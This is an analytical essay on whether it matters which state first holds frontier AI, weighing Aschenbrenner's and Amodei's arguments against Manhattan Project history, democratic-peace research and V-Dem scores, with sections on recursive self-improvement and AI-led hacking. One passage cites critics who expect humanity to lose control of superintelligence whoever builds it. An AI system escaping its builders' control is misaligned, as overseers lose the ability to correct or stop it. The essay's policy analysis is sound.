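# Advanced AI in the hands of an unrestrained state, and who should control frontier capability

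## The argument that it matters who has advanced AI first

Frontier capability is what the most capable AI systems at a given time can do, together with the means to build and run them. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of those systems, and both governments treat the work as a matter of national power. A good deal of policy since 2022 has been shaped by the worry that a government with little restraint might reach advanced AI first and use it to dominate its own people or other countries. Writers on the subject usually mean China, but the worry applies to every state that could plausibly come first, including the United States.

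Set out step by step, the argument has four premises:

1. The first holder of sufficiently advanced AI gains great power over others.
2. States differ enough in restraint that the outcome depends on which of them holds it.
3. Policy can affect who is first and how long others lag.
4. Trying to do so does not cost more than it gains.

If all four hold, the frontier should stay in restrained hands and out of others.

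The first holder is the state, or the organisation under a state's jurisdiction, that reaches a given level of AI capability before any other. Its lead over a named rival is the time until that rival reaches the same level. A state can show two kinds of restraint, sometimes one without the other. Domestic restraint limits what a government does to its own people, and external restraint limits its use of force or coercion against other states.

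Without premise 1, leading in advanced AI would be an advantage like leading in any other industry. Without premise 2, the first holder may be very dangerous, but no more so in Beijing than in Washington, and the sensible aim would be to keep anyone from getting there alone. Premise 3 is about feasibility, since a preference about who leads is useless if governments cannot act on it. Premise 4 is easy to overlook because it concerns the side effects of acting on the other three, such as haste or a frightened rival. A strong version of premise 1 makes premise 4 harder to defend, because the more power a government expects the first holder to gain, the further it will go to avoid coming second.

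### What there is to hold, copy or deny

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It consists of a very large set of numbers, typically hundreds of billions or more. These numbers start out random, so the model's output is noise. During training, a company runs huge amounts of text, code and other data through the model, and after each batch a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. After months of this on tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres, the model can write software or plan an experiment. The finished numbers are called weights, and the processing power is called compute.

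Running the model, known as inference, is a separate expense. Every answer requires a new calculation with the weights, again on specialised chips, and running many copies at once requires enough compute for all of them. The distinction matters to policy. In April 2025 the US government banned exports to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American rules. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique of American policy published in the Cairo Review in mid-2025, describes the H20 as an inference chip and reports that supporters of the ban saw it as the last hardware left to deny China.

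A state that wants to keep frontier capability to itself therefore has to guard chips, model weights and training methods, and some of these are much easier to guard than others. Chips are physical objects that few factories can make, so a government can block their export. Weights are files that fit on a few disk drives. A thief can copy them while leaving the owner's version in place, and anyone with enough compute can run the copy. Engineers can take training methods with them in memory. However, a thief who has the weights but no chips can do very little with them, which is one reason compute has drawn so much of the attention.

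### The fear of a German bomb

Physicists made the same argument about uranium in 1939 and 1940, and that case is useful because its outcome is now known.

German chemists discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and within months people on both sides had concluded that it mattered who had a nuclear explosive first. *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, a US Department of Energy history, records that the German chemist Paul Harteck wrote to his country's War Office in April 1939, promising "an unsurpassable advantage" to whichever country first used one. Harteck was making the claim in premise 1 from the side of the prospective rival.

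Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had emigrated to the United States, drafted the best-known American warning, and Albert Einstein signed it on 2 August 1939. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. Most of the letter bears on premise 3. Einstein wrote that the United States had only poor uranium ore, that the most important source was the Belgian Congo, and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He suggested that Roosevelt secure a supply of uranium and find money for experiments. He did not explain why a German bomb would be worse than an American one, perhaps because nobody in 1939 needed the explanation.

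Seven months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, came much closer to the full argument. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) called the weapon "practically irresistible" (premise 1). They added that it would kill so many civilians that Britain might find it unsuitable for its own use, but they expressed no such hope about Germany. This is premise 2, and it rests on a judgement about the character of the two governments. For premise 3, they urged secrecy because a rumour could set a German scientist thinking along the right lines. They also urged an immediate start, because separating the uranium would take at least months and it would be too late to begin once Germany had the bomb.

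They argued that, since no shelter would help, the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of a similar one. This remedy is narrower than the modern conclusion, because it gives a reason to have the weapon as well as Germany but not yet a reason to be the only holder. It also implies that a second holder cancels much of the first holder's advantage.

What followed gives premise 3 some support. In January 1941 a miscalculation by the physicist Walther Bothe led the Germans to rule out graphite for their reactors. Szilard had by then persuaded American scientists to stop publishing their results, so, as the Department of Energy points out, the Germans could not find their mistake in the open literature. They turned instead to heavy water, which was scarce, and commandos, bombers and the Norwegian resistance attacked the plant in Norway that made it. Denial therefore had at least a marginal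 effect, but Germany's own judgement mattered more. By mid-1941 its researchers doubted that any nuclear weapon was feasible. They had concluded, correctly, that weapons-grade uranium would be very expensive, and they saw no assurance of success.

The Americans did not know this, and judged German progress by their own. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory working on the bomb, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop fission bombs in 1943, a year before any American bomb would be ready. He had no intelligence on the German programme, and he wanted more effort put into his own. At about the same time, the Americans moved from research to production, while the Germans decided that their project no longer deserved priority.

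The Alsos mission, a team of Allied officers and scientists, followed the armies across Europe looking for German atomic work. In November 1944 it found papers at the University of Strasbourg confirming that the German programme had not got beyond research and development. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, its physicists were still trying to start a chain reaction in a reactor, which Enrico Fermi had done in Chicago in December 1942. The United States had been well over two years ahead for much of the time it believed it was in a race.

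This bears on premise 3, because a government that cannot measure its lead will struggle to manage it. It also bears on premise 4. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while contrary possibilities remained. His position was reasonable on its own terms, since no report could prove that a hidden programme did not exist. It also meant that fear of a German bomb could keep justifying the work for as long as the war in Europe lasted.

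Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the bomb project to deter Hitler. He recalled in *Rotblat Account* that at a dinner in March 1944, Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat had also begun to infer, from the size of the American effort and how long it was taking, that Germany was unlikely to build a bomb first. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Colleagues who had shared his original motive stayed. Some wanted to see whether the calculations were right, some hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

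The story may simplify what happened. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, relays the biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the head of the British mission had his own reasons to want Rotblat gone. The head was in a dispute with Groves over foreign scientists, and Rotblat had kept his Polish nationality. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, finds the remark about the Soviets plausible but a little too perfect.

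In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan had never been the feared rival; its experts had concluded in early 1943 that a bomb might take them ten years or more. In IEER's *Always the Target*, Rotblat says emphatically that the scientists had never thought of using the bomb against Japan. In July, seventy Manhattan Project scientists had signed a petition asking President Truman to let Japan accept or refuse stated surrender terms before he used the bomb, but the petition never got through the chain of command.

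This complicates premise 2 but does not refute it. Few people would say it made no difference whether Hitler or Roosevelt had the bomb. But Frisch and Peierls had expected the scale of civilian death to hold a democracy back, and five years later it did not hold back the United States, Britain's closest ally. The physicists had based their case on the danger from one government, and they had no say over what another government did with the result. The lead also did not last, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, years earlier than American officials had expected.

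### Aschenbrenner's version

The best-known modern statement of this argument is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript that Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, released on 4 June 2024. Its chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" applies the argument to states. Kannegieter (2024) pointed out in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner was then raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on the same thesis.

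Aschenbrenner expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does complex knowledge work at least as well as people, by about 2027. He expected these systems to then take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and the argument about states starts from that forecast.

He started with military power. Billions of automated scientists, he argued, would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show what such a gap does on a battlefield, he used the Gulf War of 1991, in which he put the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. If each calendar year brings ten years'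 worth of progress, a two- or three-year lead in superintelligence amounts to the Gulf War gap. With a fast enough takeoff, he thought, a lead of months might be enough, and the advantage would hold even against a rival with nuclear weapons. This is the strongest form of premise 1, and it depends on the rate of compression, which the chapter illustrates but does not measure.

He then argued that China could compete. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, which were good enough for AI, and by his estimate Huawei's best chip was only two to three times worse than Nvidia's per unit of cost. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total, so it could probably build the largest data centres faster. The American advantage was in algorithms, and he thought it might soon be equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100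 times larger. But he wrote that security at the laboratories was so poor that China could steal the model weights or the key methods, which a person could explain in an hour's call. His argument therefore supports a version of Premise 3 in which locking down laboratories and keeping data centres on American soil matter as much as export controls on chips.

Aschenbrenner's case for premise 2 begins with the Chinese Communist Party's record of mass surveillance, the internment of a million Uyghurs, and the crushing of Hong Kong. He argued that a dictator with superintelligence could staff the police and army with obedient machines, removing the risk of a coup or revolt that had always limited such rulers. He conceded that he did not know the Party's intentions, and he declined to rest his case on the West having better values. He considered democracies safer holders of the technology because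 they keep the means of correcting their own errors. Yet in the same passage he warned that anyone who held this power would face a terrible temptation to use it. If so, much depends on whether a democracy's checks would survive the technology, and on that point he hoped that Americans could rely on the wisdom of the framers of their constitution.

His last premise, Premise 4, was that a wide lead would let the leader slow down at dangerous moments, so trying to stay ahead would bring safety as well as power. He dismissed an early treaty as fanciful, because any party that broke it in secret could gain a decisive advantage within months. He proposed instead that the United States negotiate once it was clearly going to win. It would then offer China and other adversaries non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting a non-proliferation regime.

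The difficulty is that before that offer is made, a government that believed it was about to fall permanently behind would have every reason to attack the leader's data centres while it still could. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the incentives for first strikes would be tremendous. He treated this as a further reason for a large lead and an early deal, but a rival that shared his view of the consequences of falling behind might not wait for the deal.

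### How far the argument spread, and who rejects it

By the autumn of 2025 most of this was familiar. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorted expert opinion into three camps. It used "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build superintelligence will hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to prevail over all others and keep that position. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the paper, runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, so he has a stake in the classification, but the quotations in the paper are still informative. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail". Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compared a sole holder of superintelligence with the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In a pitch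 to investors reported by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

The idea entered government through chip policy. The Cairo Review traces it to researchers who worried about misuse of AI in general and proposed controlling compute; in 2021 and 2022 the focus narrowed to China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, tied advanced computing to national security in a speech in the autumn of 2022, and the first sweeping export controls came that October. The Trump administration dropped one of Biden's chip rules in May 2025 but kept the aim of holding China back. The same essay reports that American officials now believed that whichever country's company reached AGI first would hold a decisive strategic advantage. By 2026, laboratories and two administrations shared a version of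 the argument. The laboratories also had a commercial interest in it. In March 2025, Anthropic urged the White House to keep strict controls on chip exports to China, and those controls also hamper competitors such as DeepSeek.

Disagreement starts with premise 1. Amadori and colleagues describe a large and varied group who expect AI to take over much of human work without giving any one state the means to prevail over the rest. Kannegieter disputed the timetable, arguing that leaders who believe the contest is existential and will end within a few years can excuse almost anything, as they did when domino theory helped draw the United States into Vietnam. That warning doesn't depend on his technical case that language models could not reason, which has held up poorly. Models have since solved the abstract puzzles he offered as evidence.

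Other critics accept nearly everything Aschenbrenner claimed about the power of superintelligence but deny that its builders would control it. In their view, humanity would lose to the machine whether the United States or China built it, so it does not matter which country gets there first.

A Cairo Review essay rejects premises 3 and 4. It argues that DeepSeek's models of late 2024 and early 2025 showed that Chinese firms could build advanced systems despite the controls. It also argues that the controls had blocked agreement on safety and given Beijing a new motive to move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips come from. The evidence against premise 3 is weaker than the essay implies, because a rival's progress under restrictions does not show how far it would have got without them. The case against premise 4 has support from Amodei himself, who warned in 2017 that a race between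 the United States and China could create "the perfect storm" for safety catastrophes.

Both sides scrutinize Premise 2 the least. The Cairo Review comes closest to disputing it, arguing that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the army. That describes the companies in 2025, but the premise is about what a government would do with a far more powerful system that it could commandeer. Supporting it requires explaining what restrains governments at all.

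## What it means for a state to show restraint

A state shows restraint when it has the means and a motive to harm people but holds back. Luxembourg has never bombed a foreign capital, but that is not evidence of restraint, because it has no bombers. Advanced AI would let every government do more, so premise 2 needs an account of restraint that still applies as governments' means grow.

Domestic restraint limits what a government does to its own people. It can come from law, from institutions such as courts and legislatures that can refuse the executive, or from the government's dependence on police and soldiers to carry out its orders. External restraint limits how a state treats other states, and it applies to threats and blockades as well as invasion.

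### Record, institutions and intentions

People who argue about restraint often conflate a state's record, its institutions and its present leader's intentions. The record is what the state has done. The institutions are whatever would stop it from doing more. The intentions are what the leader would like to do. Outsiders can rarely observe these, and they can change suddenly with an election, a coup or the leader's death. Frisch and Peierls were guessing at intentions when they supposed that civilian deaths might deter Britain from using an atomic bomb.

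A state's record shows how it behaved under the limits of its time. Suppose a government has not fired on demonstrators for thirty years. Its leaders may think that shooting them is wrong, or they may doubt that the army would obey the order. The record is the same in both cases, and the difference appears only when the leaders acquire a force that will always obey them.

The limit is real, though a government can sometimes get around it. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the demonstrators around Tiananmen Square. The Party's leaders imprisoned him and sent the troops in under other commanders. Aschenbrenner expected obedient machines to remove the limit altogether, and Dario Amodei makes the same argument about powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026).

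The same reasoning applies abroad. A state may leave its neighbours alone because it would lose a war against them. If it then gains a large military lead, its peaceful record is no longer a good guide to how it will behave.

A state's restraint is easier to judge where the limits on it are already weak. The Chinese government faces few checks at home and much stronger ones abroad, including the American navy and several nuclear-armed neighbours, and its record is far worse at home. The United States government faces courts and regular elections at home but few checks when it acts against a weak country overseas, and its record is worse overseas. This suggests that both governments behave best where somebody can stop them, and that a technology that removed the limits would make both more dangerous. The pattern is rough, since each has left alone many weak countries that it could have invaded.

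### Amodei's ranking

The same essay ranks the possible holders of powerful AI by how much they worry its author. Amodei says he is concerned about those with the most access to AI, those who start with the most political power, and those with a history of repression. In order of severity, he lists:

1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, and it already has an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, which has used AI in the repression of Uyghurs.
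2. Democracies competitive in AI. They need some of these tools to defend themselves, but the tools take so few people to operate that a government could get around the safeguards that keep its army and intelligence services from turning on its own population. He adds that those safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.
3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres. Most have no company that can build a frontier model, but a government could seize the data centres on its soil and run one.
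4. AI companies. They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, but they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

Amodei ranks states by their political power, access to AI and history of repression, but he doesn't say how much weight each criterion gets, and the order depends on the weights. By his account, the United States has more access to AI than China, and few people would say it has less political power. China ranks first because of its history of repression and the chance that it will overtake the United States in AI. None of the criteria concerns how a state treats other countries.

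Anthropic's commercial interest in chip controls also bears on this ranking, since Amodei calls in the same essay for a complete stop to sales of chips and chip-making tools to China. The company also supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and his own industry comes last on the list. He admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to rank AI companies, and he asks for close scrutiny of them. This conflict of interest is a reason to check his reasoning, specifically the missing criterion.

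### "Authoritarian" and "aggressive"

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in the left-wing American magazine *Current Affairs* as a reply to Amodei's essay, argues that "authoritarian" describes how a country is governed internally and does not make it a threat to anyone else. It argues that outsiders should ask whether a state is aggressive, meaning whether it threatens others beyond its borders. Amodei had conceded that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from their government's use of AI. If so, the article argues, it is unclear why Americans should fear it.

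The article goes on to argue that, judged by aggression, the United States is much the more dangerous holder of advanced AI. Its evidence ranges from Vietnam and the wars after 11 September 2001 to the government of early 2026, which had killed alleged drug smugglers at sea without trial, seized the president of Venezuela and threatened to take Greenland by force. The list is polemical. It treats contested motives as settled, such as the claim that Washington seized the Venezuelan president to get the country's oil, and it omits China's threats against Taiwan and clashes with its neighbours. But most of the American actions listed are on public record, and the distinction doesn't depend on the list.

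Defenders of the ranking can reply that methods of domestic repression spread to other countries. Amodei points out that the Chinese government exports surveillance technology, and he thinks AI-enabled repression may become the default in the autocracies that buy it as well as in China. These exports do affect people abroad, but they differ from aggression because the buyers are willing governments. The sellers are also not all autocracies. The Israeli company NSO Group, for example, sold its Pegasus phone spyware to several authoritarian governments.

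A stronger reply is that powerful AI might make repression last longer. Dictatorships have so far ended, sometimes because the army stopped obeying. Amodei fears that a population without powerful AI could hardly overthrow a government that had it, even if several powers balanced one another and none could conquer the rest. Each would rule its own sphere, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Current Affairs calls such entrenchment disturbing but still asks why Americans should fear it. If the worry is about people in general, 1.4 billion Chinese citizens and their descendants matter a great deal. A government that its citizens cannot remove could also turn aggressive later, and they would be unable to object.

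This reply defends premise 2 but somewhat weakens the rest of the argument. If the harm is permanent repression inside China, an American lead does little to prevent it, because a government that reaches the same capability a year or two later can still use it on its own people. Preventing it would require denying China the capability altogether, which is a much larger undertaking than staying ahead.

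China may have been less aggressive than the United States only because it has been weaker. Its record abroad dates from a period in which the United States could defeat it at sea. But the same argument applies to every state whose power is about to grow, and it replaces evidence with a guess about what the state would do if it could. A person can also accept Amodei's policy without his framing. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on export controls but doubts that an aggressively adversarial framing leads to good outcomes.

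### Whether democracies are more peaceful

The magazine's objection assumes that how a state is governed has little to do with how it treats other states. Political scientists have been testing this assumption since the 1960s in research on the democratic peace. *Democratization and international conflict during and after the third wave* describes three forms of the idea. In the monadic form, democracies are more peaceful in general. In the dyadic form, democracies do not go to war with one another. In the systemic form, a world with more democracies is more peaceful.

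Testing any of them requires a count of conflicts. Much of the research uses data from the Correlates of War project, which records a militarized interstate dispute when one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses military force against another, and rates each dispute on a scale whose highest level is war. Version 5 of the data covers 1816 to 2014. A dispute can be very small, since seizing a fishing boat can count as a use of force, just as an air raid can. States with worldwide interests have more occasions for disputes, so a high count partly reflects how far a state's interests extend.

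Datasets of military interventions have a narrower scope. The International Military Intervention data, which Frederic Pearson and Robert Baumann began, list cases in which a state's regular forces enter or attack another country during a political dispute. The Military Intervention Project at Tufts University counts nearly 400 American interventions since 1776, but it covers only the United States, so it cannot be used to rank the country against others. Neither kind of dataset reliably records covert action or weapons sent to foreign militias.

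The evidence for the dyadic form is strong. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a review from Stanford University, traces the finding to Dean Babst, who in 1964 examined 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941 and found none between two independent countries with elected governments. (The review belongs to a series called "The Case for Democracy", but it gives critics a fair amount of room.) Later researchers classified each country's government year by year and checked which pairs of countries fought. Most found the same pattern.

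Something else, such as trade or a shared enemy, might produce both democracy and peace. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, Imai and Lo (2021) calculated that such a hidden cause would need to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to eliminate the association between democracy and peace. By their measure, this makes the finding at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. The calculation does not prove that democracy causes peace, but a rival explanation would need a far more powerful factor than any that critics have named.

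Only the monadic form would answer *Current Affairs*, and the evidence for it is much weaker. A 1989 study by Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali, summarised by Democracy Action Lab, examined disputes from 1816 to 1976 and found no strong relationship between a country's type of government and its involvement in conflict. Democracies started and joined disputes about as often as other states did, and they did start conflicts with non-democracies, but they were less likely to escalate to war. The results for the systemic form were mixed, because periods with a higher share of democratic pairs had more conflicts overall but fewer wars.

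*Assessing the Dyadic Nature of the Democratic Peace*, by Paul Huth and his co-authors, however, found some evidence of a monadic effect, meaning that a state's own institutions affect its behaviour whoever the opponent is. The study analysed each state separately and accounted for how satisfied it was with the existing order. Whether a crisis arose depended partly on the state's institutions, but once a crisis had begun, the decision to use violence depended mainly on who the opponent was. Democracies may therefore get into fewer crises, even if they are no gentler with an autocracy once a crisis is under way.

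Researchers disagree about why democracies rarely fight one another, and the answer matters for AI. James Fearon argued that elected leaders lose support among voters when they back down from a public threat, so their threats are more believable and other states misjudge them less often. John Owen thought perception was decisive, because citizens and leaders trust states they see as liberal and regard illiberal ones as potential threats. This let him explain apparent exceptions such as the War of 1812, between Britain and the United States, by saying that the two sides did not see each other as liberal democracies. His theory is hard to refute if exceptions can be reclassified afterwards. But if he is right, democratic institutions would do little to calm relations between the United States and China, and might make them worse.

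Christopher Layne studied four crises in which democracies came close to war, including the dispute between Britain and the United States over Venezuela's border in 1895 and 1896. He found that leaders weighed power and interest, and he saw little sign of a norm against fighting another democracy. If those calculations kept the peace, a large shift in relative power might end it.

The United States has been overwhelmingly stronger than most other democracies since 1945, so its record is a partial test of how a democracy with frontier AI would treat them. It has not gone to war with any of them, but it has coerced some. In 1954, for example, the CIA organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected government, an operation too covert to count as a war between states. The finding that democracies rarely fight each other therefore gives other democracies good grounds to expect that a democracy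 that gained frontier AI first would not invade them, but weaker grounds to expect that it would not coerce them in other ways.

People outside the democracies benefit much less from democratic restraint. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 74 per cent of the world's population now lives in autocracies. The best evidence that democracies are restrained abroad therefore concerns relations among countries with about a quarter of the world's people.

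### China, Russia, the United States and the Gulf

The report by Nord and colleagues comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg. Its main measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part covers free elections and the freedoms of speech and association they require. The liberal part covers the rule of law, civil liberties, and checks on the executive by courts and the legislature, so it is closer to domestic restraint as defined here. V-Dem bases the scores on the judgements of country experts, typically five or more per question.

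For 2025, Nord and colleagues report these scores for the United States, China, Russia and two Gulf monarchies:

| State | Liberal Democracy Index | Electoral part | Liberal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Russia | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| China | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The United States is far ahead in every column, but the order of the other three countries varies. Russia scores highest of the three on the electoral part because it still holds elections of a kind, while Saudi Arabia comes last of all 179 countries. On the liberal part, Saudi Arabia scores above both Russia and China, but the differences among the three are smaller than the margins of error. These numbers therefore give little support for ranking China's government below Russia's or Saudi Arabia's on domestic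 restraint. Amodei could still rank China as the most dangerous, but he would have to base that ranking on its access to AI.

V-Dem's score for the United States fell from 0.75 for 2024 to 0.57 the next year, by far the country's largest single-year drop since 1789. Of more than 25,000 yearly scores for all countries since then, only 36 show a bigger drop. The biggest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany occupied it. The 0.57 estimate is uncertain, with a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62. The decline was mainly in checks on the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression. The ratings for elections barely changed, partly because V-Dem rates their conduct only in election years and so carried over its 2024 ratings.

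Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100, recorded a much smaller fall. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives the United States 81, down three points in a year and 12 in two decades, and still rates it Free. Russia scored 12 and China 9. Freedom House says that no government money pays for the report, but L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* notes that the organisation has historically received American government funding, which President Trump sharply reduced. That history could suggest a bias in either direction. V-Dem, which is based in Sweden, agrees that the United States declined but differs on how much.

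The United States still has the institutions that distinguish it from the other candidates, but judgements about them go out of date quickly. A ranking based on 2024 scores would have overstated how much the legislature checked the president a year later. Nord and colleagues estimate that legislative constraints fell by a third in 2025, to their lowest level in more than a century. Neither organisation's headline score measures whether soldiers and police would refuse an order, which is the limit that AI seems most likely to remove.

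Ranking states by their conduct abroad gives a different order. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea in 2014 and in 2022 began the largest war in Europe since 1945. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. The United Arab Emirates joined the Saudi-led war in Yemen in 2015. It denies arming one side in Sudan's civil war, but United Nations experts have found the reports that it did so credible. China has not launched a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, although its troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash in 2020 and its coast guard has repeatedly fired water cannon at Philippine vessels.

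China is the most restrained of the four abroad if we count wars and interventions this century, and the United States is near the bottom with Russia, which is roughly what *Current Affairs* claims. Russia is clearly the worst if we instead judge states by whether they aim to take territory. China looks more dangerous by this measure than its record suggests, because it claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out force. The United States had until recently looked better by this measure than by its interventions, but its threats over Greenland narrow that difference. The threats also bear on the democratic peace, because Greenland belongs to Denmark, which V-Dem ranks as the most democratic country in the world.

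## What power the first holder would gain

A state with a decisive strategic advantage can prevail over every rival, including those with nuclear weapons, and then stop any of them from catching up. Premise 1 requires less. A state that could read every government's messages and shut down the power grid of any medium-sized country would have great power over others, even if it still feared a nuclear attack.

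The case for the higher bar rests on four mechanisms. AI might speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows. It might let its holder control other countries' computers, or develop weapons decades ahead of theirs. It might also let the holder attack a nuclear power without suffering retaliation.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose that a measured capability doubles every D months, and that a rival follows the same path L months behind. The leader then has 2^(L/D) times as much of it as the rival:

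| Doubling time | 4-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 4 months | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 months | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |

The first two rows reflect measurements of task length, and the last is hypothetical. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task each model can complete with 50 per cent success. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using a stricter standard of 80 per cent success.

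Task length is a poor measure of military power. A model that can finish an eight-hour programming job is not eight times as useful to an army as one that can finish a one-hour job. The better model adds little if the job splits easily into hour-long pieces, but the weaker model may be useless if the job can't be split. Task length is also measured at a 50% success rate, and armies need equipment that is more reliable than that. Their supply of shells and trained crews does not double every four months, as task length has. Task length has also become a less reliable measure of software skill, because the best models have reached 16 hours and METR considers its results above that level unreliable.

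The table is still useful because it shows that a lead measured in months can be a small advantage or a very large one, depending on how fast the technology is moving. Most estimates of the present gap between American and Chinese models are given in months.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei worries about a runaway advantage, in which each generation of AI helps build the next and the leader becomes hard to catch. Even if a rival stays 12 months behind, the leader's advantage grows from a factor of 8 to a factor of 64 when the doubling time falls from four months to two.

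Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating in this way without more staff or chips. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms, but each discovery also tends to make the next one harder. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further discovery by more than 1 per cent. If the increase is smaller, progress slows unless companies keep adding people and compute. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the corresponding increase has been well below 1 per cent.

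To estimate how close AI research is to this threshold, they multiply three quantities, whose product has to exceed 1. The first is the return on research effort, which they put at about 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each been growing roughly threefold a year. The second is the gain in capability from better algorithms. They estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third is how much each extra point adds to research effort, which therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this estimate Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching models had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

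Nobody has measured that last quantity directly. Anthropic engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so this comes to an average of 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and his colleagues think the engineers were very probably overestimating. But the benefit was rising over the period, so the latest points could be worth more than 15 per cent each if the early ones were worth almost nothing. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

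Some other evidence points towards a strengthening loop. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about how to proceed in AI research with those of human researchers, its Mythos Preview model did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. Both companies have an interest in impressing investors. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported that the model was still well short of being able to replace the company's researchers.

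The loop could also run into obstacles outside the model. New ideas need experiments, which need chips, and the easiest improvements may soon run out. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding more agents and compute to a problem will bring more repetition and waste, making progress closer to linear than exponential. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about overcoming these obstacles. In their simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years, but only after AI has fully automated software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

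The shorter doubling times since 2024 do not settle whether there is such a loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that, in a simple model, more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Cunningham and his co-authors also expect any acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. A first holder might then be far ahead in hacking but only slightly ahead in most of what an army does.

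### Hacking

Cyberattack is the mechanism with the most evidence. Amodei points out that large-scale AI-led attacks have already happened, including for state espionage. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the newest models, including Claude Mythos Preview, exceeded the earlier trend on its hacking tasks.

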